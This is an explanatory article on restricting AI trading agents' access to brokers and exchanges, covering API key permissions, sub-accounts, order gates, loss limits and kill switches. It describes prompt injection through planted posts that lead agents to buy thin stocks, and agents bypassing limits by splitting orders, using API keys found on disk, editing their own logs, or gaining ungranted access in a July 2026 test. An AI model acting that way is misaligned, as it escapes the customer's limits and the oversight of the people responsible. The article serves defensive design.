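# Restricting AI agents' access to exchange APIs and circuit breakers

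## How an AI agent reaches a market

Brokers and exchanges have begun to let language models place orders. A customer connects a model such as Claude or ChatGPT to a brokerage account and describes a strategy in ordinary English, and the model can then buy and sell shares with the customer's money. Restricting that access means deciding which accounts the model can reach, which orders go through and who can stop it once it is trading. Most of the tools for this are older than language models. Computer security researchers have worked for half a century on limiting a program to the access its job requires, and trading firms have long put risk checks between their algorithms and the exchange. Unlike a conventional trading algorithm, whose rules programmers can read, a language model turns text into orders, including text written by strangers, and nobody can list those orders in advance.

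An *agent* here is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, breaks the loop into parts. Perception modules gather prices, news and charts, and memory modules supply past experience. A reasoning step produces a candidate action, an execution module turns it into a market order under risk constraints, and the result of the trade feeds back into the next round. Containment depends mostly on the execution step, which researchers document unevenly. The survey counts 80 studies that tested a system's tradable actions in a closed loop, feeding them into a historical, simulated or live market. Only 47 of those studies reported how an order turns into a trade.

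### From text to trade

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the US retail broker, gives the example of an instruction to buy $100 of a certain stock every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. The customer types this into an AI application. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, adds the instruction to the model's input, along with descriptions of the available tools, which might fetch a quote, read the account's positions or place an order.

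The model can only produce text. When a fresh quote shows the fall, that text should include a *tool call*, a structured passage that names the order tool and fills in its fields (the stock, buy or sell, the amount, the type of order). Nothing happens in any market until the harness recognises the passage as a request and sends it on. A harness that has no order tool, or that is waiting for the customer to press a button, will send nothing.

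The harness sends the request to the broker. The older route is an *exchange API*, a software interface that lets a program read market data and place or cancel orders at an exchange or broker. A programmer has to write code for each API. Robinhood uses *MCP*, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to a language model. Robinhood runs an MCP server at a fixed web address, and any AI application that supports the standard can use the server's functions. The help page gives set-up steps for Claude, ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor and Grok. At the launch in May, Robinhood (2026) presented this connection as a replacement for workarounds and unofficial APIs.

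The request needs a credential. On an exchange API this is usually an *API key*, which identifies the account a program acts for and what the program may do. At Robinhood, the customer authenticates the agent in a desktop browser. The agent can then read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including positions, balances and order history, and trade in one of them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, calls a credential of this general kind a capability, meaning an unforgeable ticket that counts as proof that whoever presents it has permission. The broker's computers can establish which account an API key belongs to and what it allows, but not whether the customer, the model or a thief composed the order that came with it.

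The broker then checks the order against the account, for example to confirm that there is enough cash, and sends the order to a trading venue. Stock exchanges normally accept orders only from their members, chiefly brokers and market makers, so a retail customer's agent has to go through one of them. Customers of a crypto exchange often hold accounts directly with the exchange, which then acts as both broker and trading venue.

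| Point on the path | Who controls it | How access ends there |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The customer, or the company that runs the AI application | Remove the order tool, hold each call for approval, or stop the program |
| Credential | The customer, who can withdraw it; the broker or exchange, which can refuse it | Revoke the key or disconnect the agent |
| MCP server or API | The broker or exchange | Reject an order, or close the interface to one customer or to everybody |
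| Account | The customer, through funding; the broker, through its risk systems | Leave the account empty, restrict it or freeze it |
| Trading venue | The exchange | Refuse a member's orders, or pause trading |

The *order gate* is the code between the agent and the market that accepts or rejects each proposed order. It can run in the harness, in a separate program on the customer's server, or inside the broker, and a careful design may have more than one. Its location matters because whoever administers the machine it runs on can change it. Cutting off access near the agent's end of the path has another weakness, which is that it stops new orders but doesn't cancel those already waiting at the exchange.

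People use overlapping names for the controls that stop trading. A *kill switch* lets a person or a monitor stop one agent, account or firm, such as the button a Robinhood customer uses to disconnect an agent. An *automatic halt* also stops one agent or account, but a fixed rule triggers it, without a person or a model call. An *exchange circuit breaker* is a pause that a trading venue applies to every trader in a stock or a whole market after a large price move. It is designed to protect the market, and a small account can lose everything on a day when prices stay far from the trigger. AI researchers also use "circuit breakers" for an unrelated training method that interrupts harmful output inside a model.

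### A check on every order

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least privilege*, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The agent with the $100 instruction needs to read one quote and buy one stock in one account. It does not need to withdraw money, trade options or change its own limits. If its credential does not permit those actions, no error in the model's output can cause them.

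The principle of *complete mediation* requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Checking only at login is not enough, since an agent with a valid login can still send a ruinous order. The principle also discourages relying on saved results of earlier checks, because authority can change. If the customer revokes a permission at noon, an order sent a minute later has to fail. Every order also has to go through the check, so an order gate in front of the MCP server achieves little if the agent can find a working API key on the customer's disk.

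According to the same paper, the gate should block everything the customer hasn't explicitly permitted. If the customer leaves a stock off the list of those the agent may buy, the agent's order is rejected and the customer soon finds out. If the customer lists forbidden stocks instead and forgets one, the bad order goes through, possibly without anybody noticing. The gate should also be small enough to inspect line by line, because faults in protective code stay hidden in normal use, when nobody is trying to get past it.

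These restrictions make an agent less useful. Another of Robinhood's sample instructions is for the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. A customer who already had the list of permitted stocks would have little need for the agent. For such a task, the agent needs permission to trade a wide range of stocks, and the restriction has to come from something else, such as the amount of money in the account. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and a designer who breaks one for a good reason knows which part of the design to check for problems.

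An instruction in the prompt such as "never spend more than $100" makes a $10,000 order less likely, perhaps much less likely, but it is not a check in the required sense. It is part of the input the model uses to produce the order, and no code compares the order with it. Text that enters the input later, from a web page or a news item, can outweigh it. A check has to sit outside the model, in code or with people that the model's output cannot change. The 1975 paper draws a similar line between protection and features that only prevent mistakes. According to the paper, such features may make accidents rare, but it would be wrong to say that they give a system any security. A prompt instruction is a mistake-prevention feature, and a rather unreliable one. It is still worth including because it is easy to write and leaves fewer orders for the gate to reject.

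### Three kinds of failure

**Honest mistakes** can happen without an attacker or a conflict of aims. On February 22, 2026, within three days of going live, a crypto trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X and instead sent its entire holdings, worth about a quarter of a million dollars by the bot's own account. The comparison site Finder reports that the bot's instructions included the words "make no mistakes" and that an OpenAI employee had built it days earlier with $50,000.

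Finder lists precautions for retail investors, including a dedicated account, spending limits, manual approval and frequent checks of the activity feed. It concludes that none of them would have stopped this transfer, because the bot was not a customer of any of the brokers under review and everything happened in seconds. The speed of the error is a good argument against relying on somebody to watch a feed, but a cap on transfers in the wallet software works as fast as the transfer itself and would have refused this one. The case for checking beforehand is stronger because customers have so little protection afterwards. SIPC, the fund that protects US brokerage customers, covers up to $500,000 per customer in assets that go missing when a broker fails, but it does not cover trades the customer never wanted.

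**Manipulated input** can come from a *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads and the agent follows them. Trading agents are badly exposed to this because most of their work is reading. Robinhood's sample instructions send them to news, industry reports and social media sentiment, and anyone can post on social media. A size limit catches most honest mistakes, but an attacker looks for gaps in it. Somebody who holds a thinly traded stock could plant text that leads many agents to buy small amounts of it, each order well inside its limit, and sell to them at the higher price. The order gate would then limit each customer's loss but not prevent it.

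An agent **goes past its authority** when it pursues the customer's task by means the customer did not grant, even though it has understood the instruction and nobody has deceived it. Suppose a customer caps each order at $100 and asks for a rebalanced portfolio by the close of trading. The agent could place fifty orders of $100, which would comply with the cap but defeat its purpose. Or suppose the gate rejects an order, and the agent runs inside a coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex, which can execute commands on the customer's computer. The agent might search the disk, find an API key in a settings file and use it to reach the exchange without going through the gate. It could do either of these things without malice, just to complete the task. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, raised a related concern in its 2026 report. According to Finder's summary, a poorly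 designed reward function could lead an agent to optimise toward decisions that harm the investor.

An agent that tries to get around its limits is the hardest of these cases to design for. A customer who worries only about accidental errors can keep the limits in the harness, on the same machine as the agent. To stop an agent that looks for other routes, the gate and the key have to be somewhere it cannot read or write, which in practice means another machine or the broker's own systems.

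### Retail brokers open to agents

Robinhood opened its retail trading platform to customers' own AI agents on May 27, 2026, at first for shares only, with options, crypto and futures to follow. The customer opens a separate account for the agent and chooses how much money to put in it. The agent can place orders without the customer's approval if the customer has told it not to ask. Robinhood states that it does not control, supervise or audit the agents, and warns in its disclosures that AI-driven strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time.

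Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull also launched AI trading products for retail customers during the year, according to Finder. Coinbase gives the agent an isolated sub-account with limits the customer sets, while Webull connects it to the customer's main brokerage account. TradeStation, another US broker, offers a direct MCP connection on its Titan-X platform, according to *Stopgaps and fail-safes* in the trade publication WatersTechnology.

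Adoption has been quick, but the sums are still small. By early July, about six weeks after the launch, Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts. The Information reported this figure and said some customers appeared to use the accounts mainly for research, so fewer agents actually trade. With its second-quarter results, Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 accounts holding more than $100 million, or roughly $1,000 an account, according to LCX, a crypto exchange that also publishes news. On the October 27 earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev put the assets at over $250 million, according to a Chinese translation published by the financial news site 金融界 (金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026)). Robinhood (2026) reported total platform assets of $383 billion at the end of that month, so the agent accounts held less than 0.1% of the total.

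Tenev also said on the call that customers can now run an agent inside the Robinhood app, without an outside tool such as Claude Code or Codex. With an outside tool, the harness belongs to the customer or an AI company, and Robinhood has no contact with the order until it reaches its MCP server. Robinhood runs the harness for the in-app agent, so it can hold back a tool call before it becomes an order. The May disclaimer concerned third-party agents on other companies' software, so it fits the in-app agent much less well.

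## Accounts and keys: what the agent can touch

An order gate can check only the requests that pass through it. If the gate fails or the agent bypasses it, only the limits on the credential and the account remain. The customer sets most of them once, when creating the key or opening the account, and the exchange applies them to every request automatically.

### What a key permits

An API key usually has two parts, an identifier and a secret. The program sends the identifier with each request and uses the secret to sign the request's contents. The exchange verifies the signature, checks the key's permissions, and accepts or refuses the request. Binance's *What Are API Keys and Security Types?* describes one type of key where the exchange and the customer share the secret, and another where the customer generates a pair of keys and gives the exchange only the public one. With either type, one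 program can compose an order and another can sign it.

A new key at Binance, the largest crypto exchange, can only read data, according to Binance's *Quick Start*. The customer must switch on any other powers. The main ones cover *spot* trading (buying and selling the asset itself), *margin* trading (doing so with borrowed money), and futures and options (contracts whose value depends on the asset's price). Binance's *Account API Trading Status (USER_DATA)*, a developer reference, also lists switches for moving money between the customer's own accounts. Kraken, a US exchange, divides the powers differently, according to its *API key permissions*.

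| Power | Binance | Kraken |
|---|---|---|
| Read balances and history | One permission, on by default | Separate permissions for balances, open orders, closed orders and the ledger |
| Place orders | One permission for spot and margin, others for futures and options | One permission to create and modify orders |
| Cancel orders | Comes with the trading permission | Its own permission |
| Borrow | Its own permission | None listed |
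| Trade only in named markets | A list of allowed symbols | None listed |
| Move money between the customer's accounts | Its own permissions | None listed |
| Withdraw | Its own permission, only for keys tied to fixed network addresses | Its own permission |

A Kraken customer can give a monitoring program a key that can cancel the agent's orders but not place any, which is useful for a kill switch. Binance lets customers restrict a key to a single market, such as bitcoin against the dollar-linked token USDT. At Kraken, the customer would have to enforce that restriction in the order gate.

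The *write scope* of an agent's access is the range of orders it permits, from none for a read-only key to orders that can lead to unlimited losses. Robinhood sets the write scope through the tools on its MCP server. A version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* from soon after the launch lists ten tools. Seven fetch information, one simulates an order and returns warnings, and the other two place and cancel orders. None of them withdraws money, and the agent could then only buy shares and sell those it had bought. Finder reports that Robinhood has since added options and crypto. A customer who connected an agent in May should check what it can trade now, because the broker can widen the write scope after the customer has assessed the risk.

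Read access is the safest permission, but it still carries risk. A prompt injection could make an agent disclose what it has read, and anyone who learns of a large position could use that information to trade against it. At Robinhood, the agent can also see the account numbers of the customer's other accounts. Some firms plan to offer only read access. Charles Schwab is developing MCP connections that let outside AI tools retrieve balances and do research but not start transactions, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Customers have to place the trades themselves, which rules out any strategy that depends on trading while they are asleep.

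A key can also be tied to a list of network addresses, so that the exchange refuses requests from anywhere else. Binance requires this for withdrawals. According to a help page that Binance (2018) last updated in March 2025, shared-secret keys are read-only by default unless the customer supplies such a list, but the customer can turn that default off. Kraken recommends the restriction to all customers and claims that it prevents almost all misuse of a leaked key. That may well be right about a thief using the key from another address, but the restriction doesn't stop an agent that has misread its instructions or followed an attacker's, because the agent's orders come from the customer's own machine, which is on the list.

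Expiry has a similar gap. Kraken issues a token for its streaming connection, which carries private data such as balances and open orders. Somebody who copies the token has 15 minutes to use it before it expires, but a program that holds the key can request another. Binance advises customers to replace their keys and delete the old ones at least once a month. Few retail customers are likely to keep that up by hand, and an agent searching a disk might find a forgotten key from last year's experiment.

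### When the deposit caps the loss

A *sub-account* sits under the customer's main account and has its own balance and often its own keys. Several exchanges now offer one for agents. Binance (2026) announced Agent OS, its platform for connecting AI applications, on August 20. Customers can assign each agent its own sub-account there. Bybit, another crypto exchange, places every connected agent in an "AI Sub-Account" by default. Nobody can log in to that account through the website or app, so programs can trade in it only through the API.

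*Binance permite a agentes de IA operar*, from the Argentine broadcaster Cadena 3, reports on a TechCrunch interview with Jeff Li, a vice president of product at Binance. Li said that Binance blocks withdrawals from agents' sub-accounts by default. Binance sets no separate limit on how much an agent may trade or lose, so the limit is the amount the customer transfers in. When the interviewer asked about an agent controlled by a prompt injection, Li again pointed to the sub-account.

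Whether a deposit really works as a limit depends on the write scope. Suppose the customer deposits an amount D and the agent buys assets worth L × D, borrowing whatever the deposit does not cover. If the price then falls by a fraction f, the account is worth

D × (1 − L × f).

A customer who buys without borrowing cannot lose more than the deposit, because a price cannot fall by more than 100%. If the customer borrows to buy assets worth five times the deposit, a 20% fall in price wipes out the deposit. After a 30% fall, a customer who deposited $1,000 has assets of $3,500 and a debt of $4,000, so the customer has lost the deposit and owes another $500.

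Short positions are worse because a stock's price can rise without limit. To sell short, a trader borrows shares, sells them and has to buy them back later. An agent with a $1,000 deposit that shorts $1,000 of a stock has $2,000 in cash. If the price triples, buying the shares back costs $3,000, which is $1,000 more than the agent has. The buyer of an option can lose only what it cost, but Robinhood warns that certain complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment.

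Exchanges and brokers try to prevent negative balances by *liquidation*, which means closing a losing position by force while the account still has some value. This usually works when prices move gradually. It can fail when a stock opens 30% lower after overnight news, because nobody could have sold at the prices in between. Who pays the shortfall depends on the contract. The crypto exchange BTSE states that liquidating a sub-account affects only the collateral in that sub-account, not the main account. At a stockbroker, a person with two accounts will generally owe the debt from either one, even if the app shows them separately.

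Agents on Binance can use margin and futures as well as spot trading inside the dedicated sub-account, according to Finance Magnates' *Binance Creates Operating System for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs*. This matters for Li's argument because the deposit caps losses on spot purchases, but it caps losses on futures only if liquidation works in time or the exchange absorbs the difference. A customer who wants to be certain of the cap should leave borrowing and derivatives off.

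The deposit also stops capping losses if more money can enter the account. One Binance permission lets a key move funds instantly between the main account and a sub-account. An agent with that permission could refill its sub-account after a loss, perhaps reasoning that the strategy needs more capital to recover. Automatic top-ups have the same effect, as does a customer who keeps adding $500 to a losing agent's account.

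Lobstar Wilde, the bot that tried to tip a stranger in February and sent away everything it had, had no separation between its spending money and the rest of its funds. It used no broker, and a plain crypto wallet lacks permissions like those in the table above, so anyone who can sign for the wallet can send everything in it. The builder could still have set up the equivalent of the dedicated account that Finder recommends to brokerage customers. If the bot had only had access to a second wallet holding a week's worth of tips, the same error would have caused a small loss.

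A separate account prevents some useful trades. An agent confined to $1,000 cannot rebalance the customer's retirement savings or hedge a large holding in another account, even if it can see both. The protection also depends on how much the customer chooses to deposit. After three good months, the customer is likely to trust the agent with more money, even though it has not become any less likely to make a ruinous mistake.

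### Losing money without a withdrawal

A key that can trade but not withdraw prevents the most direct theft, in which somebody sends the account's balance to their own address. Customers often find this reassuring, but the account can still lose money, because whoever controls its orders may be able to arrange who takes the other side of its trades.

An attacker who can make a victim's account place trades can take money from it without withdrawing anything. For example, a coin might normally trade at $1 and have few buyers or sellers. The attacker could buy 10,000 coins for $10,000, offer them for sale at $5 each, and make the victim's account place a $50,000 *market order*, which buys at whatever prices are on offer. Because few others are selling, the order soon reaches the attacker's coins, and the account receives 10,000 coins. Once the price returns to $1, they are worth $10,000, and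 the other $40,000 has gone to the attacker through an ordinary trade.

Attackers attempted this at scale on Binance in March 2018. In a statement the next day, Binance (2018) traced the preparations to early January, when customers began receiving links to imitation websites. Most of the phishing took place around February 22 and used web addresses that differed from the real one only by two small dots under the letters. After collecting a customer's login details, the attackers created a trading API key on the account and then took no further action.

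On March 7, between 14:58 and 14:59 UTC, they used all the keys together to place many market orders for Viacoin (VIA), a thinly traded coin, paying with bitcoin. The price shot up, and 31 accounts that the attackers had stocked with VIA sold at the peak. The attackers immediately asked to withdraw the bitcoin from those accounts. By then Binance's automatic risk system had detected the abnormal trading and halted all withdrawals on the exchange, so none of the requests succeeded. Binance also froze the attackers' VIA, and they lost coins of their own.

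Binance said in the statement that all funds were safe, but conceded further down that some customers' bitcoin had been used to buy VIA or other coins from traders uninvolved in the attack, and that it could not reverse those trades. Bloomberg's *This Crypto Exchange Is Offering a $250,000 Bounty for Hacker Tip-Offs* (2018) noted this too. Binance did not say how many customers were left with overpriced coins or how much they lost. Its account deserves some caution because it was defending its reputation at the time, though the admission is the most believable part because it went against Binance's interest.

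Binance stopped the theft when the attackers tried to withdraw the bitcoin. No restriction on the victims' API keys had prevented the purchases. A list of allowed symbols would not have helped those customers, because the attackers created the keys and would have left trading unrestricted. An attacker who hijacks an agent by planting text in its input does not need two months of phishing, because the agent already has a working key. A list does help in that case, provided the customer creates the key and the agent cannot create another. To repeat the scheme against an agent limited to bitcoin, the attacker would have to move one of the deepest markets in crypto, which would take far more money than pushing up VIA did.

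The symbol list is one of the more worthwhile of these restrictions for an agent that trades a few large markets, because it adds protection with little effect on the agent's work. An agent searching for little-known companies can't use one, even though it trades in thin markets, where another trader can most easily set the price it pays.

### Who holds the secret

In the simplest set-up, the agent's harness holds the key. The customer pastes the secret into a settings file, and the harness reads it at startup. Binance recommends keeping secrets in configuration files or environment variables so that they don't end up in published code by accident. This is sensible advice for a conventional trading program, but an agent that can run commands on the same machine can often read both places and use the key to bypass the order gate.

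The alternative is to give the secret to a separate service and let the agent send only proposals. FinAgent Orchestration, a research tool for testing language-model traders, works this way with real Robinhood accounts. According to FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, the customer signs in at Robinhood, and the service encrypts and stores the resulting tokens. For each run, the service reads the portfolio, fetches quotes for the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index and anything the customer already owns, and then prompts the model for orders. The service's code can reduce or reject any proposal before it goes to Robinhood. It also blocks sales of shares the customer doesn't hold, so the model cannot open a short position.

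Two settings must be on before an order can reach the market. One is a tick box for each agent, so connecting a brokerage account does not enable every agent the customer owns. The other is a server setting that is off by default and cannot be changed from the dashboard. When it is off, the service runs the whole procedure with the customer's real portfolio, has Robinhood review each order, and records the order as skipped. This lets the customer spend a month watching what the agent would have done.

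Fireblocks, which safeguards crypto assets for businesses, applies the same division to agents that make payments. In its *x402 agent spending controls*, the agent never has the private keys and asks Fireblocks to sign each payment. The company says the agent enforces no spending limit of its own, so the customer sets every limit at Fireblocks.

A signing service protects the secret, but it will still sign a bad order that complies with the rules. It also holds many customers' credentials in one place, which makes it a more attractive target than any single laptop. The separation works only if the agent cannot change the service. FinAgent Orchestration keeps its server settings, including the switch that lets orders through, in a file on the machine that runs it. That is fine as long as the model can only return a list of orders, but a model given a tool for running commands on that machine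 could turn the switch on.

Coinbase deals with this by keeping the settings on its own servers. According to The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading*, customers change an agent's limits by logging in with a password and two-factor authentication, and the agent cannot change them through its own connection. In November, though, Coinbase had not yet released the control for choosing product categories, so customers could not use it to allow shares and forbid derivatives.

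Proposals somewhat limit an agent's freedom and speed. FinAgent Orchestration's agents can buy only well-known American shares or more of what the customer already holds, and each account can have only one live run at a time. These limits matter little to a retail customer who trades a few times a day. They would matter more to a firm whose agent reacts to prices within milliseconds, but a language model is too slow for that kind of trading.

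### Routes that nobody granted

A permission list works only if the agent has no other way into the systems the list covers. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test gained access that nobody had granted them.

An agent can also enter a brokerage account with the customer's own login. With the password, it can do everything the customer can, and there is no way to let it read the account but not transfer money. Many customers have handed over their passwords anyway, according to Axios reporting in IBTimes UK, and banks including JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley now block outside agents that try to enter accounts this way. Schwab's chief executive said his firm was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. A customer who has restricted an API key should also check that the agent cannot use a browser in which the brokerage website is still open.

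The July incident led banks to examine the agents they had built. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported on November 23 that several large and mid-sized banks had set up internal teams to study how the models got past their restrictions and whether the banks had similar weaknesses. The banks have since narrowed the credentials they give to agents, separated agents from critical systems and isolated test environments from daily operations. They also limit how long an agent can keep working, keep passwords and records out of its reach, and prepare backup plans in case they have to shut one down. A time limit barely affects a task that should take ten minutes, and it gives an agent that has strayed from its task less time to find another way in.

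The report relies on unnamed sources, only one of whom described the time limits and backup plans. It names no bank that has adopted them, and it covers agents across banking, from payments to wealth management, so it is weak evidence about trading. Some of the controls existed before July. According to the Reuters text in Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, banks tested, reinforced or extended these existing controls as needed, and no bank had yet suffered such an incident.

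The same text explains why the banks keep activity records separate from the agents. They want a record of which systems an agent used, what it did there and whether a person approved, and they want to prevent the agent from altering that record. An agent that can edit its own log can hide a mistake from the people who decide whether to stop it, even if it doesn't intend to deceive them. For example, an agent told to clear up errors might delete the entries for failed trades because they look like clutter. Missing entries can also make other controls fail, since an order gate that adds up the day's purchases from the log will allow too many.

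Trading agents have an advantage here because the broker or exchange keeps its own record of every order, which the agent cannot access. But that record has a large gap. According to Cadena 3, Li told TechCrunch that Binance cannot see an agent's reasoning for a trade, which takes place on the customer's computer or inside the AI application. The exchange can show that an agent bought 10,000 coins at five times the usual price, but not that it had just read a planted post recommending them. To reconstruct what led to the trade, the customer needs a copy of everything the model read and wrote, and a program other than the agent should save it to storage that the agent cannot change. The agent can still keep its own notes for the next trade, but nobody should treat them as the log.

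## Limits checked before an order goes out

A deposit caps what an agent can lose, but the agent could still lose the whole deposit in one order. The order gate can prevent this by comparing each proposed order with the customer's limits and the current state of the account, then sending or refusing it. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule already requires US brokers with direct access to an exchange to run checks of this kind, and a retail customer needs a fairly short set of them.

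### The gate as an algorithm

The gate keeps a record of the account's positions, the orders still waiting at the exchange, the orders of the last 24 hours and a recent market price for each product. It also tracks the account's current value, W, and its highest value so far, W_max. When the agent proposes an order, the gate works through these steps:

1. Read the order into fixed fields (product, buy or sell, quantity, order type, price). Reject it if a field is missing or impossible, such as a negative quantity.
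2. Reject it if the product is not on the permitted list.
3. Multiply the quantity by the highest price the order could pay. Reject it if the result exceeds the per-order limit.
4. Add that value to the account's positions and pending orders. Reject it if the total exceeds the exposure limit.
5. Add the value to that of all orders from the last 24 hours. Reject it if the total exceeds the volume limit.
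6. Compare the order's price with the market price. Reject it if the two differ by more than a set percentage, or if the market price is out of date.
7. Count the orders of the last minute. Reject the new one if there are too many.
8. Compute the drawdown, (W_max − W) / W_max. Reject the order if the drawdown exceeds the loss limit.
9. Record the order as pending and send it to the broker.

The volume limit in step 5 deals with the agent that splits a large purchase into fifty orders of $100. It should cover a rolling 24 hours, because a limit per calendar day would let the agent spend the full amount just before midnight and again just after. Step 7 catches a program stuck in a loop.

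Step 6 would have blocked the purchase in the earlier example, where an attacker offers $1 coins at $5. This check needs a reference price that an attacker cannot easily move. If the gate uses the latest trade price as its reference and allows a 5% difference, each purchase at 4% above the reference raises it for the next one, and five in a row lift the price by about 22%. A price from a few minutes earlier, or from a second exchange, is harder to push up.

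The drawdown in step 8 depends on which balance it is measured from. If an account grows from $10,000 to $12,000, a 5% limit measured from the peak takes effect at $11,400, while the customer is still $1,400 ahead. Measured from the original deposit, it takes effect at $9,500, after the agent has lost the $2,000 profit and $500 of the deposit. The gate also has to adjust for deposits and withdrawals, because otherwise it would count a $1,000 withdrawal as a loss, and a new deposit could hide a real loss.

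When the gate rejects an order, it should tell the agent why and record the reason in a log the agent cannot edit. An agent that has confused dollars with shares can then correct itself. The reason also shows an agent how to get past the limit, since an agent told that its order is "over $500" could place two orders of $300 instead. That is acceptable if the exposure and volume limits are tight enough, because splitting an order does not get around them.

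### Orders that arrive together

Suppose an account with a $2,000 exposure limit holds $1,500 of shares, and the agent proposes two $500 purchases a few milliseconds apart. Either purchase alone would bring the total to exactly $2,000. If the gate counts only completed purchases, its records still show $1,500 when the second order arrives, so both orders pass and the account ends up with $2,500 of shares. Programmers call this a race condition. The gate avoids it by treating the checks and the entry in step 9 as one indivisible operation, so it cannot start checking the second order until it has recorded the first.

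Pending orders matter even when the agent is slow. An agent could leave ten orders to buy at 20% below today's price. None of them is a position yet, but a sharp fall could fill them all within a minute. The gate should therefore count each order until the broker confirms that it has expired or been cancelled. A lost connection isn't confirmation, because the order may have arrived. Coinbase's documentation describes a similar precaution for the small payments that agents make for market data. Each payment carries a unique identifier, and an agent has to reuse it when retrying a request that timed out, because a new identifier could reserve the money twice.

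### Letting the agent reduce risk

Applying these limits to every order could trap the customer in a losing position, because an agent that had used up its daily volume could not sell a falling stock. Coinbase never blocks a cancellation. Its spending limits don't apply to orders that close a position, or to the exits attached to an order, which sell automatically once the price reaches a chosen profit or loss.

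Such an exemption needs a careful definition. An account with 100 shares can sell 100 to close its position, but selling 150 would leave it 50 short. Two simultaneous orders to sell 100 can also leave it short if the gate ignores pending orders. Cancelling an order isn't always safe either, since it may be the stop-loss that protects the customer.

The price check should still apply to closing orders, because a sale far below the market price gives money to the buyer. But during a crash, the check could delay a sale the customer badly wants. A reasonable compromise is to allow a wider price range for closing orders than for new purchases.

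### A $10,000 account

For example, a customer with $10,000 in cash and no borrowing sets limits of $500 per order and $2,000 per 24 hours, and a 5% loss stop, but no limit on total exposure. On Monday the agent proposes six $500 purchases of the same stock. The first four pass and use up the $2,000. The gate rejects the fifth and sixth because either would bring the 24-hour volume to $2,500.

The account now holds $2,000 of stock and $8,000 in cash. If the stock falls 25%, the account drops to $9,500 and reaches the 5% stop. The gate then refuses new purchases, but the customer still owns the shares. If the company fails, the loss grows to $2,000, or 20% of the account, four times the percentage the customer chose.

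A stop that also sells the shares would do better when prices fall gradually, but like liquidation, it cannot help with an overnight gap. If the stock closes 20% down and then opens 45% down, the loss rises from $400 to $900.

The volume limit also resets each day. If the price holds steady, the agent can buy another $2,000 of the same stock daily and have the entire account invested by Friday.

| Sudden fall in the stock | Loss on Monday, with $2,000 invested | Loss on Friday, with $10,000 invested |
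|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | $500 |
| 25% | $500 | $2,500 |
| 45% | $900 | $4,500 |
| 100% | $2,000 | $10,000 |

A total exposure limit of $2,000 would have held the agent to the figures in the Monday column all week, but it would also keep at least 80% of the customer's account in cash at all times. Even the original limits interfere with some reasonable requests. An agent told to move the whole account from technology shares into bonds could sell the shares at once if closing orders are exempt, but would need five days to buy the bonds.

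The loss stop is more useful against a slow drain. Suppose the agent buys and sells $2,000 of a thinly traded coin every day and loses 1% each time to fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. Every order is within the limits, but the account loses $20 a day. The loss stop, the only check in the algorithm that adds up the agent's losses, ends this after about 25 days.

### Coinbase's Agent Controls

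On November 11, Coinbase announced controls much like those in the example, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). Customers can set a maximum size for each trade and a maximum volume per 24 hours. They can also set "auto-stop", a percentage portfolio loss after which the agent stops trading until the customer turns trading back on in the app. As described, auto-stop blocks trades but does not sell what the agent has bought, so the loss can keep growing, as it did in the example.

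The agent can read these limits but not raise them, because they are stored on Coinbase's servers and changing them requires the customer's login. They cover crypto, shares and futures. Coinbase checks edited orders as well as new ones. Otherwise, an agent could place a $100 order and then edit it to $10,000. If a limit applies to an order that Coinbase cannot value, Coinbase refuses the order.

Coinbase does not cap an agent's orders unless the customer sets spending limits. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of blocking whatever the customer has not explicitly permitted, a new agent would start with a limit of zero, which pauses all agent orders on Coinbase, and the customer would raise it from there. This would add a step before the first trade, and some customers would no doubt give up or set a very high limit.

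The per-order limit is also slightly inexact, because Coinbase estimates an order's value when the agent submits it and leaves out fees. A market order can cost more than the limit if it fills at worse prices than Coinbase estimated. The agent can avoid this by stating how many dollars to spend instead of how many coins to buy. A *limit order*, which sets the worst acceptable price, also fixes the maximum cost before fees.

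When Coinbase launched the product in June, it compared the arrangement to giving the agent a gift card instead of a bank account, and promised to add spending limits later. The comparison fits an agent that trades coins in an isolated portfolio, but not one that trades US futures, which agents can trade only in the customer's default portfolio. Customers therefore lose the isolation for the riskier product. Spending limits also do not apply to transfers between the customer's portfolios. A customer who relies on the deposit as a cap should give the agent access to only one portfolio.

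The planned control over product categories will miss some errors. Coinbase found in tests that weaker models sometimes order the wrong product, for example ether priced in dollars instead of ether priced in the dollar-linked token USDC. Both products are in the crypto category, so only a list of individual products would catch this error.

### Five constraints on a prediction-market agent

A *prediction market* sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 35 cents implies a probability of roughly 35%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, describe Raven-Agent, which they built to trade on one such market, Polymarket. A language model estimates how likely each event is. Ordinary code then chooses the trades, sets the stakes and enforces five hard constraints:

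- a cap on the size of each trade;
- a cap on the total value of open positions;
- a cap on each event, covering all the contracts that depend on it;
- a stop-loss that closes any position whose loss exceeds a fixed fraction of its cost;
- a halt on new positions once the drawdown passes a threshold.

The code also rejects orders based on old market data and orders for contracts outside an approved list.

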